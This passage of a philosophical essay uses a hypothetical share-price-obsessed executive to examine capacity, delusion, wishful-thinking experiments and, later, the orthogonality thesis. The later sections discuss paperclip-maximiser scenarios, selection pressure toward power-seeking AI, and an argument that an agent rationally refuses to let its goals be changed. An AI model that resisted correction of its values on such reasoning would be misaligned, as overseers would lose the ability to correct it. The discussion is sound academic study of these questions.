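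With the figures used earlier, the executive would do the overhaul if she expected sixteen injuries from skipping it, so her value is not a trump card. Someone with a trump card would skip it however many people she expected to be hurt. Such a person could be described as unable to weigh one thing against another, as the judge did, or as weighing them and always getting the same answer. If she is weighing them, the objection must be to what she values.

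### Can a value be a symptom?

Tan and her colleagues call such values pathological, meaning that they come from the illness. The idea is attractive because a woman whose priorities changed when she fell ill may not be speaking for herself when she refuses treatment. But the reasoning can easily become circular. A doctor might call a patient's values pathological because they lead her to refuse treatment, then disregard the refusal because her values are pathological.

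A Japanese survey suggests the worry is realistic. *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* (2022) reports how 73 members of mental health review boards judged a single case. Twenty-five thought the patient lacked capacity, and 22 of them cited the psychology of the illness, such as the desire to be thin, as their reason. The other 48 thought the patient had capacity, at least to a good degree, but 40 of them still would not have respected a refusal of treatment. If most members would override the patient either way, their decision can't depend on their view of the patient's capacity.

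One alternative is to ask whether the patient's choice makes sense within her own account of her life and illness. Van Elburg and colleagues describe Goldberg's proposal for such a test, and Miller Tate's reply that patients with long-standing anorexia would pass it easily because their values fit with each other and with their sense of who they are. The executive would pass for the same reason. After twenty years of watching the share price, she could use it to explain every decision she had made about the plant.

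Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose that doctors should test whether patients can value things, without judging what they value. They define valuing something as thinking that it matters, whether or not one wants it, so a value is a kind of evaluative belief. They divide the ability into four parts: having values, being able to call on them, reasoning from them to a decision, and acting on that decision. A severely depressed patient who doesn't care whether he lives or dies may lack the first. Someone so terrified of needles that she can't think about anything else she cares about has lost the second, at least for the moment.

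Harcarik and colleagues apply this account to patients interviewed about anorexia. One described part of the mind asking for help while another part was "screaming at you to run 600 miles in the opposite direction". Harcarik and colleagues treat such a conflict as a failure of practical reasoning if the patient can't resolve it. Another patient, whose mother had brought food to the hospital, longed to eat it but could not when the moment came, which was a failure to act on a decision. Neither patient was ruled by a single value. Both had other values that mattered a great deal to them, but the illness kept those values from determining what they did.

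A patient would lack capacity under the proposal only if the impairment were substantial and explained by some dysfunction of the mind or brain. Harcarik and colleagues accept that people with very unusual aims may pass. Their example is a person who feels that a healthy limb is alien and asks for an amputation after comparing life with the distress and life without the limb. Someone who steadily ranked thinness above life, and whose reasoning and actions followed from that, would seem to pass as well. So would the executive, who can readily call on her values and act on them. Doctors could use the test to identify people whose values no longer guide them, but not to identify distorted values, which Harcarik and colleagues do not think doctors should judge.

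Jennifer Hawkins takes a very different approach. She would allow a finding of incapacity when a patient is making a serious mistake about her own good and has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. This avoids the problem of the consistent patient, but it requires a doctor to say what is good for her, which defenders of patients' autonomy will not like. It also wouldn't apply to the executive, because she mostly harms other people.

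The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum objects to adding any new criterion without evidence that it would identify people who are impaired, leave others alone, and lead different assessors to the same conclusion. Harcarik and colleagues admit that they don't have this evidence yet. They reply that the existing interview can handle the hard cases only if "appreciation" is expanded to include valuing, which would raise the same problems.

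### Beliefs that people do not act on

Someone can also hold an alarming belief and do almost nothing about it. *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* (Bortolotti and Miyazono, 2015) discusses the classic example of a man who says the hospital nurses want to poison him, then eats the food they bring. *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder* (Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas, 2023) describes a patient who believed the CIA had surrounded the hospital to kill him, but went out, unconcerned, to buy ice cream. Eugen Bleuler introduced the term "double bookkeeping" for this in 1911.

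Stephensen and colleagues interviewed 25 patients, nearly all with schizophrenia, and 24 described living in two realities, the ordinary shared world and a private one. Eighteen of them took the private one to be deeper or truer. When they were well enough to keep the two apart, they usually did not act on the private one in the ordinary world, though in acute phases the two could collide. None of the patients was acutely psychotic during the interviews, so the interviews show double bookkeeping when it is most orderly.

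These patients differ from David Lewis. His two maps were of the same town, so he would have had to correct one once he compared them. The patients knew they had two realities and didn't think the same standards applied to both. If the food is poisoned only in the private reality, it isn't odd to eat it in the ordinary one.

Bortolotti and Miyazono offer a simpler explanation for some cases. Schizophrenia often weakens motivation, so a patient might really believe something and intend to act on it, but never do so. This could explain why the man doesn't report the nurses to the police, but it is less good at explaining why he eats. They also stress that many delusions do lead people to act, for example by changing jobs, moving to other cities or breaking off contact with their families.

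People with delusional disorder typically act on their beliefs. They have a lasting delusion, often about something that could be true, such as a partner's infidelity, without the wider changes in experience found in schizophrenia. Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard (2026), in *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia*, say that people with this condition live in a single world, the one they share with everyone else, where they look for proof of their delusion, try to persuade others of it, and act on it. Rossi Grauenfels and colleagues read 46 case histories by the psychiatrists who first defined the condition and found double bookkeeping in only one. They think doctors today would probably place that patient on the schizophrenia spectrum. Their evidence has a weakness, because the early psychiatrists already regarded the two conditions as distinct and may have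 chosen cases that showed the difference clearly.

The executive is much closer to these patients than to the man who eats the poisoned food, because her attachment to the share price determines how she spends the maintenance budget and whom she lays off, while his belief has little effect on what he does. But psychiatrists would not call her deluded. Under the American diagnostic manual, a false belief that involves a value judgement counts as a delusion only if the judgement is "so extreme as to defy credibility", and caring too much about share prices is common in business.

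She also treats facts differently from someone with a delusion. The psychiatrist Karl Jaspers had a patient with delusions of jealousy who remembered that someone had once called his wife a "floral arrangement". The patient decided that it referred to her affair with a Mr Blum, because *Blume* is German for flower. Emil Kraepelin, who distinguished the condition from schizophrenia, observed that such patients work away at contradictions and unclear facts until the delusion is coherent. This makes their beliefs less accurate. If the executive did this, she might blame jealous rivals for Friday's fall in the share price, when in fact it fell because Tuesday's rumour had worn off. She would then be much worse at predicting the price, and so at raising it.

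## When does wanting something distort beliefs about it?

Kraepelin's patients distorted facts to fit a delusion, and people with no illness may do the same to fit a wish. Wishful thinking is believing something more strongly because one wants it to be true. If the executive were prone to it, she would expect the share price to rise whenever she hoped it would, which would make her a poor forecaster.

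Behaviour that looks like wishful thinking often has another explanation. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) discusses an experiment in which some people played the plaintiff in a lawsuit, others played the defendant, and all predicted how much the judge would award. The plaintiffs predicted larger awards than the defendants did. They wanted larger awards, but they may also have concentrated on their own side's evidence while preparing, and remembered that evidence best.

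### Forecasting a price one wants to be high

Mayraz therefore gave everyone the same evidence and varied only what they had to gain. In his experiment, 145 Oxford students looked at charts of past wheat prices and predicted the price on day 100, which could be anything from £4,000 to £16,000. About half were "Farmers", who would sell wheat at that price, and the rest were "Bakers", who would buy it. In most sessions, every extra £1,000 on the price earned a Farmer £1 and cost a Baker £1. Everyone could also earn a bonus for an accurate prediction, and the predictions didn't affect the price.

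The Farmers' predictions were £452 higher on average. That is less than 4 per cent of the range, but if the roles made no difference, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand experiments. The real difference in belief may have been larger, because a cautious Farmer might have named a low price on purpose so that he would at least get the bonus if the price fell. Mayraz left out thirteen students who admitted to shading their predictions. Including them reduces the gap to £390.

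Paying students more for accuracy did not reduce the gap. It was £298 when the largest possible bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2, and £645 when it was £5, though the increase may be due to chance. The gap was larger when the chart was harder to read. It was £635 on the six charts that left students least confident, compared with £269 on the other six.

The gap was £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the least confident. If the students had thought the task was hopeless and just named a number they liked, the least confident should have been the most biased.

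Other researchers have had trouble finding the same bias. Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022) ran a modified version of *Farmers and Bakers* online, in which the Bakers predicted prices $427 higher than the Farmers did. But they describe paying participants only a fee and a reward for accuracy. If nobody's earnings depended on the price, the Farmers had little reason to hope for a high one. The same researchers asked cattle producers to predict the prices of bulls they had seen on video. The producers were too optimistic, but the bias disappeared among those who also had breeding data.

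Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, gave people a financial stake in what they were estimating. A computer chose between two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with five red and three blue. The 222 participants knew how likely the computer was to choose the mostly blue urn. They then saw five balls drawn from the chosen urn, each put back before the next draw, and after each one they said how likely the urn was to be the mostly blue one. Some participants received £10 if it was and 10p if it wasn't, so every blue ball was good news for them.

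Someone who starts at even odds and sees one blue ball should move to a credence of 5/8. On average, the participants updated by about the right amount, and no more for good news than for bad. People with £10 at stake also reached much the same beliefs as people who would earn an equal amount from either urn. *Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts, 2017) even found that people gave more weight to bad news than to good news.

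Barron's participants were uncertain about the urn but didn't show wishful thinking, so uncertainty alone can't be enough to produce it. They could work out exactly what each ball meant, whereas a student looking at a jagged price chart has to interpret it. Wishes may distort beliefs only when the evidence is open to interpretation in this way.

Distortion may also depend on whether people are hoping for a gain or dreading a loss. In an experiment by Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, 60 people in Amsterdam watched a striped pattern flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. One direction meant a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock a few seconds later, whatever they answered. They correctly identified 72.3 per cent of the patterns that meant no shock and 68.6 per cent of those that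 meant a possible shock. The gap was about 8 points for the patterns that were hardest to tell apart and about 2.5 points for the others.

Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money and found differences of 4 to 17 percentage points. In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, half could lose 50p from a starting sum whenever one pattern appeared, and the other half could gain 50p. Both groups had the same expected earnings. The people facing losses were about 14 points worse at recognising the pattern that meant a loss. Those who could gain money showed a small bias towards pessimism instead.

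If these results apply to the executive, hope will distort her beliefs less than fear will. She may judge fairly well how far good news will raise the price, but underestimate the chance of a collapse or an accident.

### Judging an act and predicting its effects

Money may also influence belief less than morality does. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) asked people about invented moral dilemmas, such as whether to kill one person to save several, and real ones, such as capital punishment. The more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less good they expected it to do. Logically, these beliefs don't have to go together, since someone can think that executing murderers is wrong in itself and also that it deters murder.

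This could be because people who expect an act to do little good judge it more harshly. To test whether moral judgments can also change factual beliefs, Liu and Ditto had people read essays arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself. The essays didn't mention its costs or benefits, but they changed what readers believed about both. Moral and factual beliefs were also more strongly linked among people who thought they knew a lot about the subject. In *Motivated Political Reasoning*, Barron, Becker and Huck similarly found that thinking about moral values affected people's factual beliefs, but a financial reason to distort them did not.

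In *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto suggest that people confuse what is morally good with what works. People find it uncomfortable to think that the right act will have terrible results, or that a wrong one would have helped, and they can avoid the discomfort by adjusting their beliefs about the facts. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call this "factualization" and add that people who share a moral view then reinforce one another's version of the facts.

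This matters most if the executive's problem is an evaluative belief. Suppose she thinks a good chief executive raises the price. Delaying the repairs then seems right to her, and if she is like Liu and Ditto's participants, she will come to think the delay is fairly safe. This can happen even if she doesn't enjoy the thought, as long as it fits better with what she already believes about her duty.

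### Executives and bankers who bet on themselves

Executives reveal some of their beliefs by how they handle their own money. Many receive options to buy their firm's shares at a fixed price for up to ten years. Their careers already depend on the firm, so a cautious executive whose options are well in profit should use them early, sell the shares and invest elsewhere. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) studied the heads of 477 large American firms between 1980 and 1994 and identified those who persistently held their options too long. On average, these executives did not earn significantly more than the stock market as a whole, so they don't seem to have been acting on inside knowledge.

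Their firms also invested differently. Suppose a chief executive overestimates the return on every project by a quarter. A project that returns only 80 cents on the dollar seems to her to break even, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so she will invest too much if she has the cash. If she doesn't, she could sell new shares, but she is reluctant to because she thinks investors undervalue the firm. Her investment should therefore rise and fall with the firm's cash flow. Malmendier and Tate found this pattern among the executives who held their options too long, especially at firms that depended on selling shares.

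An executive counts as overconfident under the stricter test in *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) if she holds stock options into their last year when the shares are already worth at least 40 per cent more than the fixed price at which the options let her buy them. About 20 per cent of chief executives met this test in the early data and about 40 per cent in later data.

It is less clear that wanting a high price made the executives overconfident. Malmendier and Tate mention their strong personal stake in the firm's success, but also their tendency to think they control how projects turn out, and the difficulty of telling a good manager from a lucky one even afterwards. Boards may also prefer to appoint confident people. In *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020) report that executives who hold their options too long score lower on general ability,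 and that less able executives also invest more when the firm has more cash, so some of those who hold too long may just be poor judges of what a firm is worth.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, applied the same idea to managers who turned home loans into securities for investors. If these managers had known house prices were about to crash, they should have sold their own homes or put off buying between 2004 and 2006. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more housing. They seem to have believed in what they were selling. Their jobs gave them a motive to believe in it, but people who expected house prices to rise may also have been more likely to take such jobs.

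A stake in a high price doesn't always have this effect, as Toby Lenk's gloom on eToys's first day of trading shows.

### Enjoying a hopeful belief and paying for it

Economists have tried to explain wishful thinking without assuming that people are bad at reasoning. In the best-known model, by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, people get pleasure now from expecting good things later. Hopeful beliefs add to this pleasure but lead to worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that people hold whatever beliefs best balance the pleasure against the harm from worse decisions.

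Mayraz works this out for his own experiment. Suppose a Farmer's honest forecast of the price is $\mu_0$ and he moves it to $\mu_1$. Let $\kappa$ be how much he gains from each extra pound on the price, $\sigma^2$ how uncertain he is about the price, and $\alpha$ the size of the accuracy bonus. Let $\eta$ be the weight he gives to pleasant expectations, which leaves $1-\eta$ for what he actually receives. Leaving out the parts that the move doesn't affect, he maximises

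$$\eta\,\kappa\,\mu_1-(1-\eta)\,\alpha\,\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term is the pleasure and the second is the expected loss of bonus. The pleasure grows steadily as he raises his forecast. The loss grows with the square of the error, so a small departure from the truth costs him almost nothing, and he always departs from it a little. He stops where a further step would cost as much as it adds:

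$$\mu_1-\mu_0=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\cdot\frac{\kappa\,\sigma^2}{\alpha}$$

The bias is therefore larger when he has more to gain or is less certain, and smaller when mistakes cost him more. Multiplying the bonus by five should reduce the bias to a fifth.

Mayraz's rival model, which has no such balancing, multiplies a person's honest probability for each outcome by $e^{\psi f}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here $f$ is how good the outcome would be for him and $\psi$ is how optimistic he is by temperament. If $\psi$ times the difference in $f$ between a good and a bad outcome is 1, an honest probability of 0.5 for the good outcome becomes 0.73, but one of 0.01 becomes only 0.03. For the Farmer, this model gives a bias of $\psi\kappa\sigma^2$, which depends on stakes and uncertainty in the same way as before but not on how harmful mistakes would be.

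The experiments favour Mayraz on that last point. His results are inconsistent with the bias shrinking to a fifth, and Engelmann and colleagues could not reduce the bias in their first three experiments either, even when they raised the reward for accuracy as much as 200-fold. Their participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, so they had noticed the larger reward, but the extra effort did not help them identify a pattern that had already disappeared.

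In their fourth experiment, trying harder did help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, which was long enough to count at least some of them. A larger reward reduced the bias among people who said they sometimes counted, but people who never counted were as biased for £10 as for 5p. Those who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed no clear bias.

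Engelmann and colleagues conclude that people don't decide how much to deceive themselves by weighing the benefits against the risks. They suggest that self-deception is easy up to a limit and impossible beyond it, and that clearer evidence lowers the limit. On this account, more serious consequences for being wrong make someone less biased only if they give that person a reason to look more carefully and there is evidence to find.

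The size of the stake may matter less than either formula implies. When Engelmann and colleagues raised the possible loss from 10p to £5, people felt more anxious but were hardly more biased. In Mayraz's experiment, halving the stake roughly halved the bias, but those sessions had too few students to rule out chance. So the executive may care ten times too much about the price without being ten times as biased about it.

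*Choosing to Disagree* (Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi, 2024) applies the first kind of model to investors. Each investor has some private information about what a share is worth, and the market price reflects everyone's combined information. Investors enjoy looking forward to their profits. An investor who overrates her own information feels more certain about the future, so investors become overconfident. If she thinks other people's information is poor, the price seems less informative to her, which makes her less certain, but she also expects it to be easier to make money from them.

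In the model, every investor ignores prices that carry little information. A minority learn from prices that carry more, but nearly everyone ignores prices that are almost perfectly informative, because a share then trades so close to its true value that an investor who ignores the price loses very little. Good evidence therefore does not prevent a distortion in this model if investors lose little by ignoring the evidence.

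These models seem to require a person to know the truth to decide how far to stray from it. In an earlier draft, *Choosing to Disagree in Financial Markets* (2019), Banerjee, Davis and Gondhi reply that an investor has only one set of beliefs and need not know the true odds. She only has to behave as if straying too far from accuracy would harm her, perhaps because she has learned this from experience. The executive could therefore be accurate about one subject and hopeful about another without keeping the two in separate compartments.

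### Which of the executive's beliefs should bend

The overhaul example shows how little someone can lose by holding a false belief. With her weights and her honest beliefs, the executive expects 40 from skipping the overhaul, which is 55 for the share price minus 15 for three expected injuries. Suppose she persuades herself that nobody will be hurt. Her colleague, who gives the share price its proper weight, could do the same.

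| | Choice | What they look forward to | What they can really expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive, honest | Skip | 40 | 40 |
| Executive, hopeful | Skip | 55 | 40 |
| Colleague, honest | Overhaul | −4.5 | −4.5 |
| Colleague, hopeful | Skip | 5.5 | −9.5 |

The executive would skip the overhaul anyway, so the false belief costs her nothing and spares her some dread. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model she will adopt it if she gives any weight at all to pleasant expectations. The colleague's false belief changes his choice and leaves him 5 worse off. It is worth having only if

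$$5.5\,\eta-9.5\,(1-\eta)>-4.5$$

which means that he has to give pleasant expectations more than a third of the total weight.

The executive gains from the belief only because she cares somewhat about the workers. Someone who didn't care about them could read the injury forecast calmly, but the executive dreads it, which gives her a reason to avoid it even when it is free.

The same reasoning applies to the scandal. If she could convince herself that there would be no scandal, she would look forward to 85 instead of 40, and again she would skip the overhaul either way. Because she values a high price so much, she has a stronger motive to deceive herself about the scandal than about the injuries. If this were her only decision, the model would predict that her beliefs about the scandal are unreliable, even though she is supposed to be good at forecasting it.

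The difference comes from the rest of her work. She uses her beliefs about reporters and investors to decide when to release bad news, whether to buy back shares, and what to tell analysts, and the share price will be lower if those beliefs are wrong. Over the years she will also have collected far more evidence about the price than about injuries, so her hopes will distort her beliefs about it less, as with the people who counted the dots.

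This should make her most accurate about how the price will respond tomorrow to an announcement today. She can see the response by the end of the day, can't dispute it, and has seen hundreds like it. Such prompt feedback should reduce wishful thinking, but this is an inference from the effect of clear evidence. Engelmann and colleagues never told participants after each answer whether it was right, and the bias generally lasted throughout their experiments.

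Her belief about whether the price is deserved is harder to check, because nobody ever announces what the price should have been. She can read a rise as investors recognising the firm's quality and a fall as their failure to recognise it, much as Malmendier and Tate's overconfident executives think the market undervalues their firms. A mistake here may also do her little harm by her own standards, since she can forecast Friday's price from rumours and earnings without deciding what the firm is worth. A forecast of the price ten years from now lies in between, because she will eventually learn whether it was right, but too late to correct the decisions she makes this year.

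She gets even less evidence that could correct her beliefs about harm to the workers. Serious accidents are rare, so a neglected plant can run for years without one, and each safe year seems to support her beliefs. When an accident happens, she can blame a careless worker or bad luck. She also dreads accidents more than she hopes for anything at the plant, and dread produced the clearest bias in the experiments.

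So if reporters covered every accident at the plant, and being wrong about safety began to lower the share price, she might become more accurate about injuries without caring more about them.

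## Would a better reasoner correct the value?

Extra intelligence, like extra press coverage, might make the executive more accurate without changing what she cares about. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a general claim of this kind, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal (his term for a terminal value). "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. He was writing about artificial minds, and his examples include one that only wants to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island and one that only wants to make paperclips.

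Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means. He allows some exceptions to his orthogonality thesis. A very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But he doesn't think the thesis depends on Hume's theory of motivation. Even if some beliefs about what is good can move people to act, an agent could have another desire that outweighs them, or could become very intelligent without ever forming them.

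### Being paid to want something

The *Orthogonality Thesis* article on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in mathematics and AI, separates two versions of the claim. The weak version is that an intelligent mind with a given goal is possible. The strong version adds that such a mind need not be more complicated than others, less efficient, or unaware of something about itself. The only difficulty comes from the goal itself, which may be impossible to achieve, like making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

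In the article's main argument, aliens come to Earth and offer us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how many paperclips a plan would produce, or looking for a plan that produced more. We would remember to grow food, because hungry workers would make fewer paperclips, and we would pay for research that might improve the factories later. None of this reasoning depends on why we want the paperclips, so an agent that wanted them for their own sake could reason just as well.

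The same argument works for the executive. Suppose a charity offers to prevent 1.8 more injuries at other firms for every point the share price rises, and 1.8 fewer for every point it falls. Her colleague counts an injury as five points, so each point on the price is now worth 1 + 1.8 × 5 = 10 to him. His figures now match hers, at 40 for skipping the overhaul and −22.5 for doing it. He skips it and starts to study reporters and investors as closely as she does. He does this without any strange or damaged way of thinking, which shows that she could too.

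An opponent could object that this kind of argument proves too much, because some possible minds must also think that 2 + 2 = 5, and we wouldn't expect them to be good engineers. Arbital's article accepts that this objection applies to an argument based only on the number of possible minds. It doesn't apply to the argument from payment, because a mind can want paperclips without making any mistake, whereas a mind that adds wrongly will get its forecasts wrong.

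Unlike the executive, the colleague wanted the price only as a means, so he would lose interest in it at once if he found out that the charity was a fraud. The argument shows that someone can do the reasoning that serves an odd goal, but not that the goal will survive as the reasoning improves. Arbital's article concedes that the strong version would be false if some goals turned out to be much harder than others for an agent to keep.

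### Possible and likely

A company could in principle have a head who wants its share price to be a prime number, but nobody expects this to happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, then write as if they had shown that the two are almost unrelated. Bostrom's paper supports only the first claim, and he notes that giving a very intelligent machine a goal of one's choice might be hard in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong also begins with possibility, arguing that superintelligent agents with almost any goal could exist, both as mathematical ideals too demanding to build and as real machines.

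How often intelligence and a particular goal go together depends partly on how minds develop. *Orthogonality is expensive* describes a planner with three separate parts: a model of the world, a goal, and a procedure for finding the plan that best serves the goal. The goal could be replaced without changing the other parts. But such a planner has to store a lot of information that its current goal doesn't require, and work out every decision from scratch. A system needs less memory and computation if it learns directly which actions serve its goal. The goal then shapes everything the system learns, and the system does badly if it is given a different one.

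After twenty years, the executive probably works more like the system that needs less computation. If the board told her to start running the firm for safety, she would manage safety only moderately well, though she would still understand investors very well. Her value and her knowledge are hard to separate, which makes the value harder to correct. This doesn't undermine the weak version of the thesis, since she could have had the same goal from the start.

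*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the paperclip story "highly unrealistic". Evolution produced perception, learning and reasoning because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that any animal cares only about paperclips. Bostrom would agree, since he expects even an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and its young. But he thinks a machine with a different history need not care about these things. The executive did evolve and has the usual concerns, but evolution did not fix how much weight she gives an injury relative to the share price.

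Competition could also favour some goals. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that an intelligent agent could want almost anything, but argues that when agents compete and improve themselves, the winners will tend to be those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. It doesn't expect those winners to hold human morals or to care only about making paperclips. Similarly, if company boards dismiss people who let the share price fall, many of those who remain may care a lot about it, though none of them reasoned their way to caring.

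A link between intelligence and goals might be bad news for human values. According to Arbital's article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is a significant probability that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful mind that reflects on itself. He adds in a comment that if so, he thinks human values are more likely than making paperclips to be among the unstable goals.

### Are some ends irrational in themselves?

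Moral realists have a more hopeful reason to expect a link: a good enough reasoner might find out which things really are better. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if there are objective moral truths and an AI can act on them, it would depart from our list of values only where the list was wrong.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* gives a fuller argument that better reasoning would correct the value. A machine capable of taking over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there can't be a married bachelor, though neither is learned by observation. If general reasoning can reach these truths, the essay argues, it should also reach the truth that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not. We would expect a real genius to be right about evolution, even though we can imagine one who is right about everything else and wrong about that. Natural selection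 shaped people to have children, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they have since used to criticise their own instincts. The essay puts the probability that the orthogonality thesis is true at about 50 per cent.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the disagreement comes from using "intelligence" in two senses. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's sense. The other sense is the general intelligence that people have. People sometimes reflect on their goals, change them, and act on the new ones, and a mind that surpassed us in every respect should be able to do this too. Müller and Cannon say that someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could think it over and stop.

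However, an agent can find fault with a goal by reflection only if something is wrong with the goal. Derek Parfit's best-known example of a faulty goal, which Bostrom quotes, is a man who cares about pleasure and pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a mild headache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he minds it as much as anyone would. He isn't mistaken about the facts, but his preference seems irrational. If it is, Hume was wrong about which preferences can be irrational.

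Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational. He says only that the man need not be unintelligent, since he could choose the surgeon, compare prices and book the operation without making any planning mistakes.

The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in 2009, and *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her defence and answers it. Street points out that on Parfit's description the man is almost at war with himself, because on Monday he plans the agony that he tries to escape on Tuesday. To remove this conflict, we can suppose that he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on Tuesdays too. Street asks us to imagine him feeling the pain but staying calm, perhaps like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. He is then much less obviously irrational, because he isn't suffering in the ordinary way.

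The reply is that Street has changed the example. If Tuesday's pain bothers him less, he has a sensible reason to choose it that has nothing to do with the name of the day. Suppose instead that he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. A machine will make him feel the Tuesday suffering in full, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as he did at first.

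This seems right about the example, but it relies on our finding the second choice irrational. Street can resist that judgement, because on her view what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values. If we don't share the man's values, our surprise at his choice is weak evidence about his reasons. According to a reader's comment on the blog exapologist (2013), she calls people like him "ideally coherent eccentrics", a group that includes a perfectly consistent version of the cruel emperor Caligula.

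Even if Parfit is right, his example may not help against the executive. The man's preference is suspicious because it draws an arbitrary line, and he already cares about pain on the other six days. The same criticism would apply to an executive who cared about the share price only on the day of the annual meeting, but ours cares about it every day. If a realist is right about her, her mistake is giving the share price too much weight. A mind that wanted only paperclips would not even be treating similar things differently. To show that reflection would correct such a mind, a realist needs an argument that the goal itself is worthless, in addition to an argument against arbitrary lines.

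### Would knowing the truth move her?

Even if there is such an argument, and a far more intelligent version of the executive understood it, she might still not care. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, points out that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and allows that a superintelligence would be excellent at moral reasoning. That skill could leave its goal unchanged, even if the goal were to make paperclips.

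The usual way to close this gap is moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than other specialists to be internalists, so the share is probably smaller.

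Dung then argues that internalism wouldn't help even if it were true. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice but have no inclination to follow it. Internalists can accept that someone could behave like this. They say that when she calls an act wrong, she isn't making a sincere moral judgement, perhaps because she is only repeating how other people use the word. But describing her this way doesn't change what she will do. Likewise, if the executive calls the delay wrong and then orders it anyway, an internalist can say that she didn't really mean "wrong", but that doesn't make the workers any safer.

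*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) lists three conditions for the hopeful view that a better reasoner would correct its values: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn it, and knowing it compels the agent to act on it. Häggström doubts that all three hold but thinks the possibility deserves some probability.

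Häggström also explains why an agent might examine its goal carefully and still keep it. The agent needs a standard to judge whether another goal would be better, and until it changes its mind, that standard is its present goal. Arbital's article makes the same point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees that he would then kill them.

We can offer the executive a pill that reduces the weight she gives the share price to its proper level. After taking it she would do the overhaul, which is worth −22.5 by her present weights. Without it she will skip the overhaul, and by the same weights she expects 40 from doing so. She refuses the pill because it would leave her 62.5 worse off on this one decision. Her colleague would refuse a pill that gave him her weights, because it would take him from −4.5 to −9.5 by his own. Neither of them is reasoning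 badly, and greater intelligence would only help them see more clearly what the pills would do.

She would accept the pill if investors trusted a reformed chief executive enough to raise the share price by more than 6.25 points, because taking it would then be worth more to her than refusing. Bostrom lists several similar reasons for an agent to change its own goals, such as becoming a partner that others can trust. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it meets unless a paperclip-maker starts to care about ecosystems, and promises a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it does. The paperclip-maker agrees because the change will lead to more paperclips.

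The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a very intelligent paperclip-maker couldn't just see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for that reason had never really had paperclips as its final goal. He now admits that this answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals of this kind are possible, which is what the realist disputes.

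People do change their goals after reflection. Häggström suggests that this may be because we don't know exactly what we want, and try out different aims until one suits us. Bostrom thinks people let their values drift partly for the same reason. If so, the executive has a better chance of correcting her value than the paperclip-maker. She hasn't settled exactly how much each thing matters to her, and she probably also wants to be a good head of the firm and to be right about what that involves. Because she has those wishes, an argument that safety matters more could weaken her attachment to the price. Without them, she could accept the argument and still value the price as much as before.

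### Learning what the goal refers to

The pill example assumes that the executive knows exactly what she wants, and that learning about the world doesn't change that. Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts both assumptions. She rejects the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent, and also the opposite view, that all minds come to want the same thing as they become more intelligent. Her own view, which she calls obliqueness, lies between the two. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change what an agent wants, but different agents need not end up agreeing.

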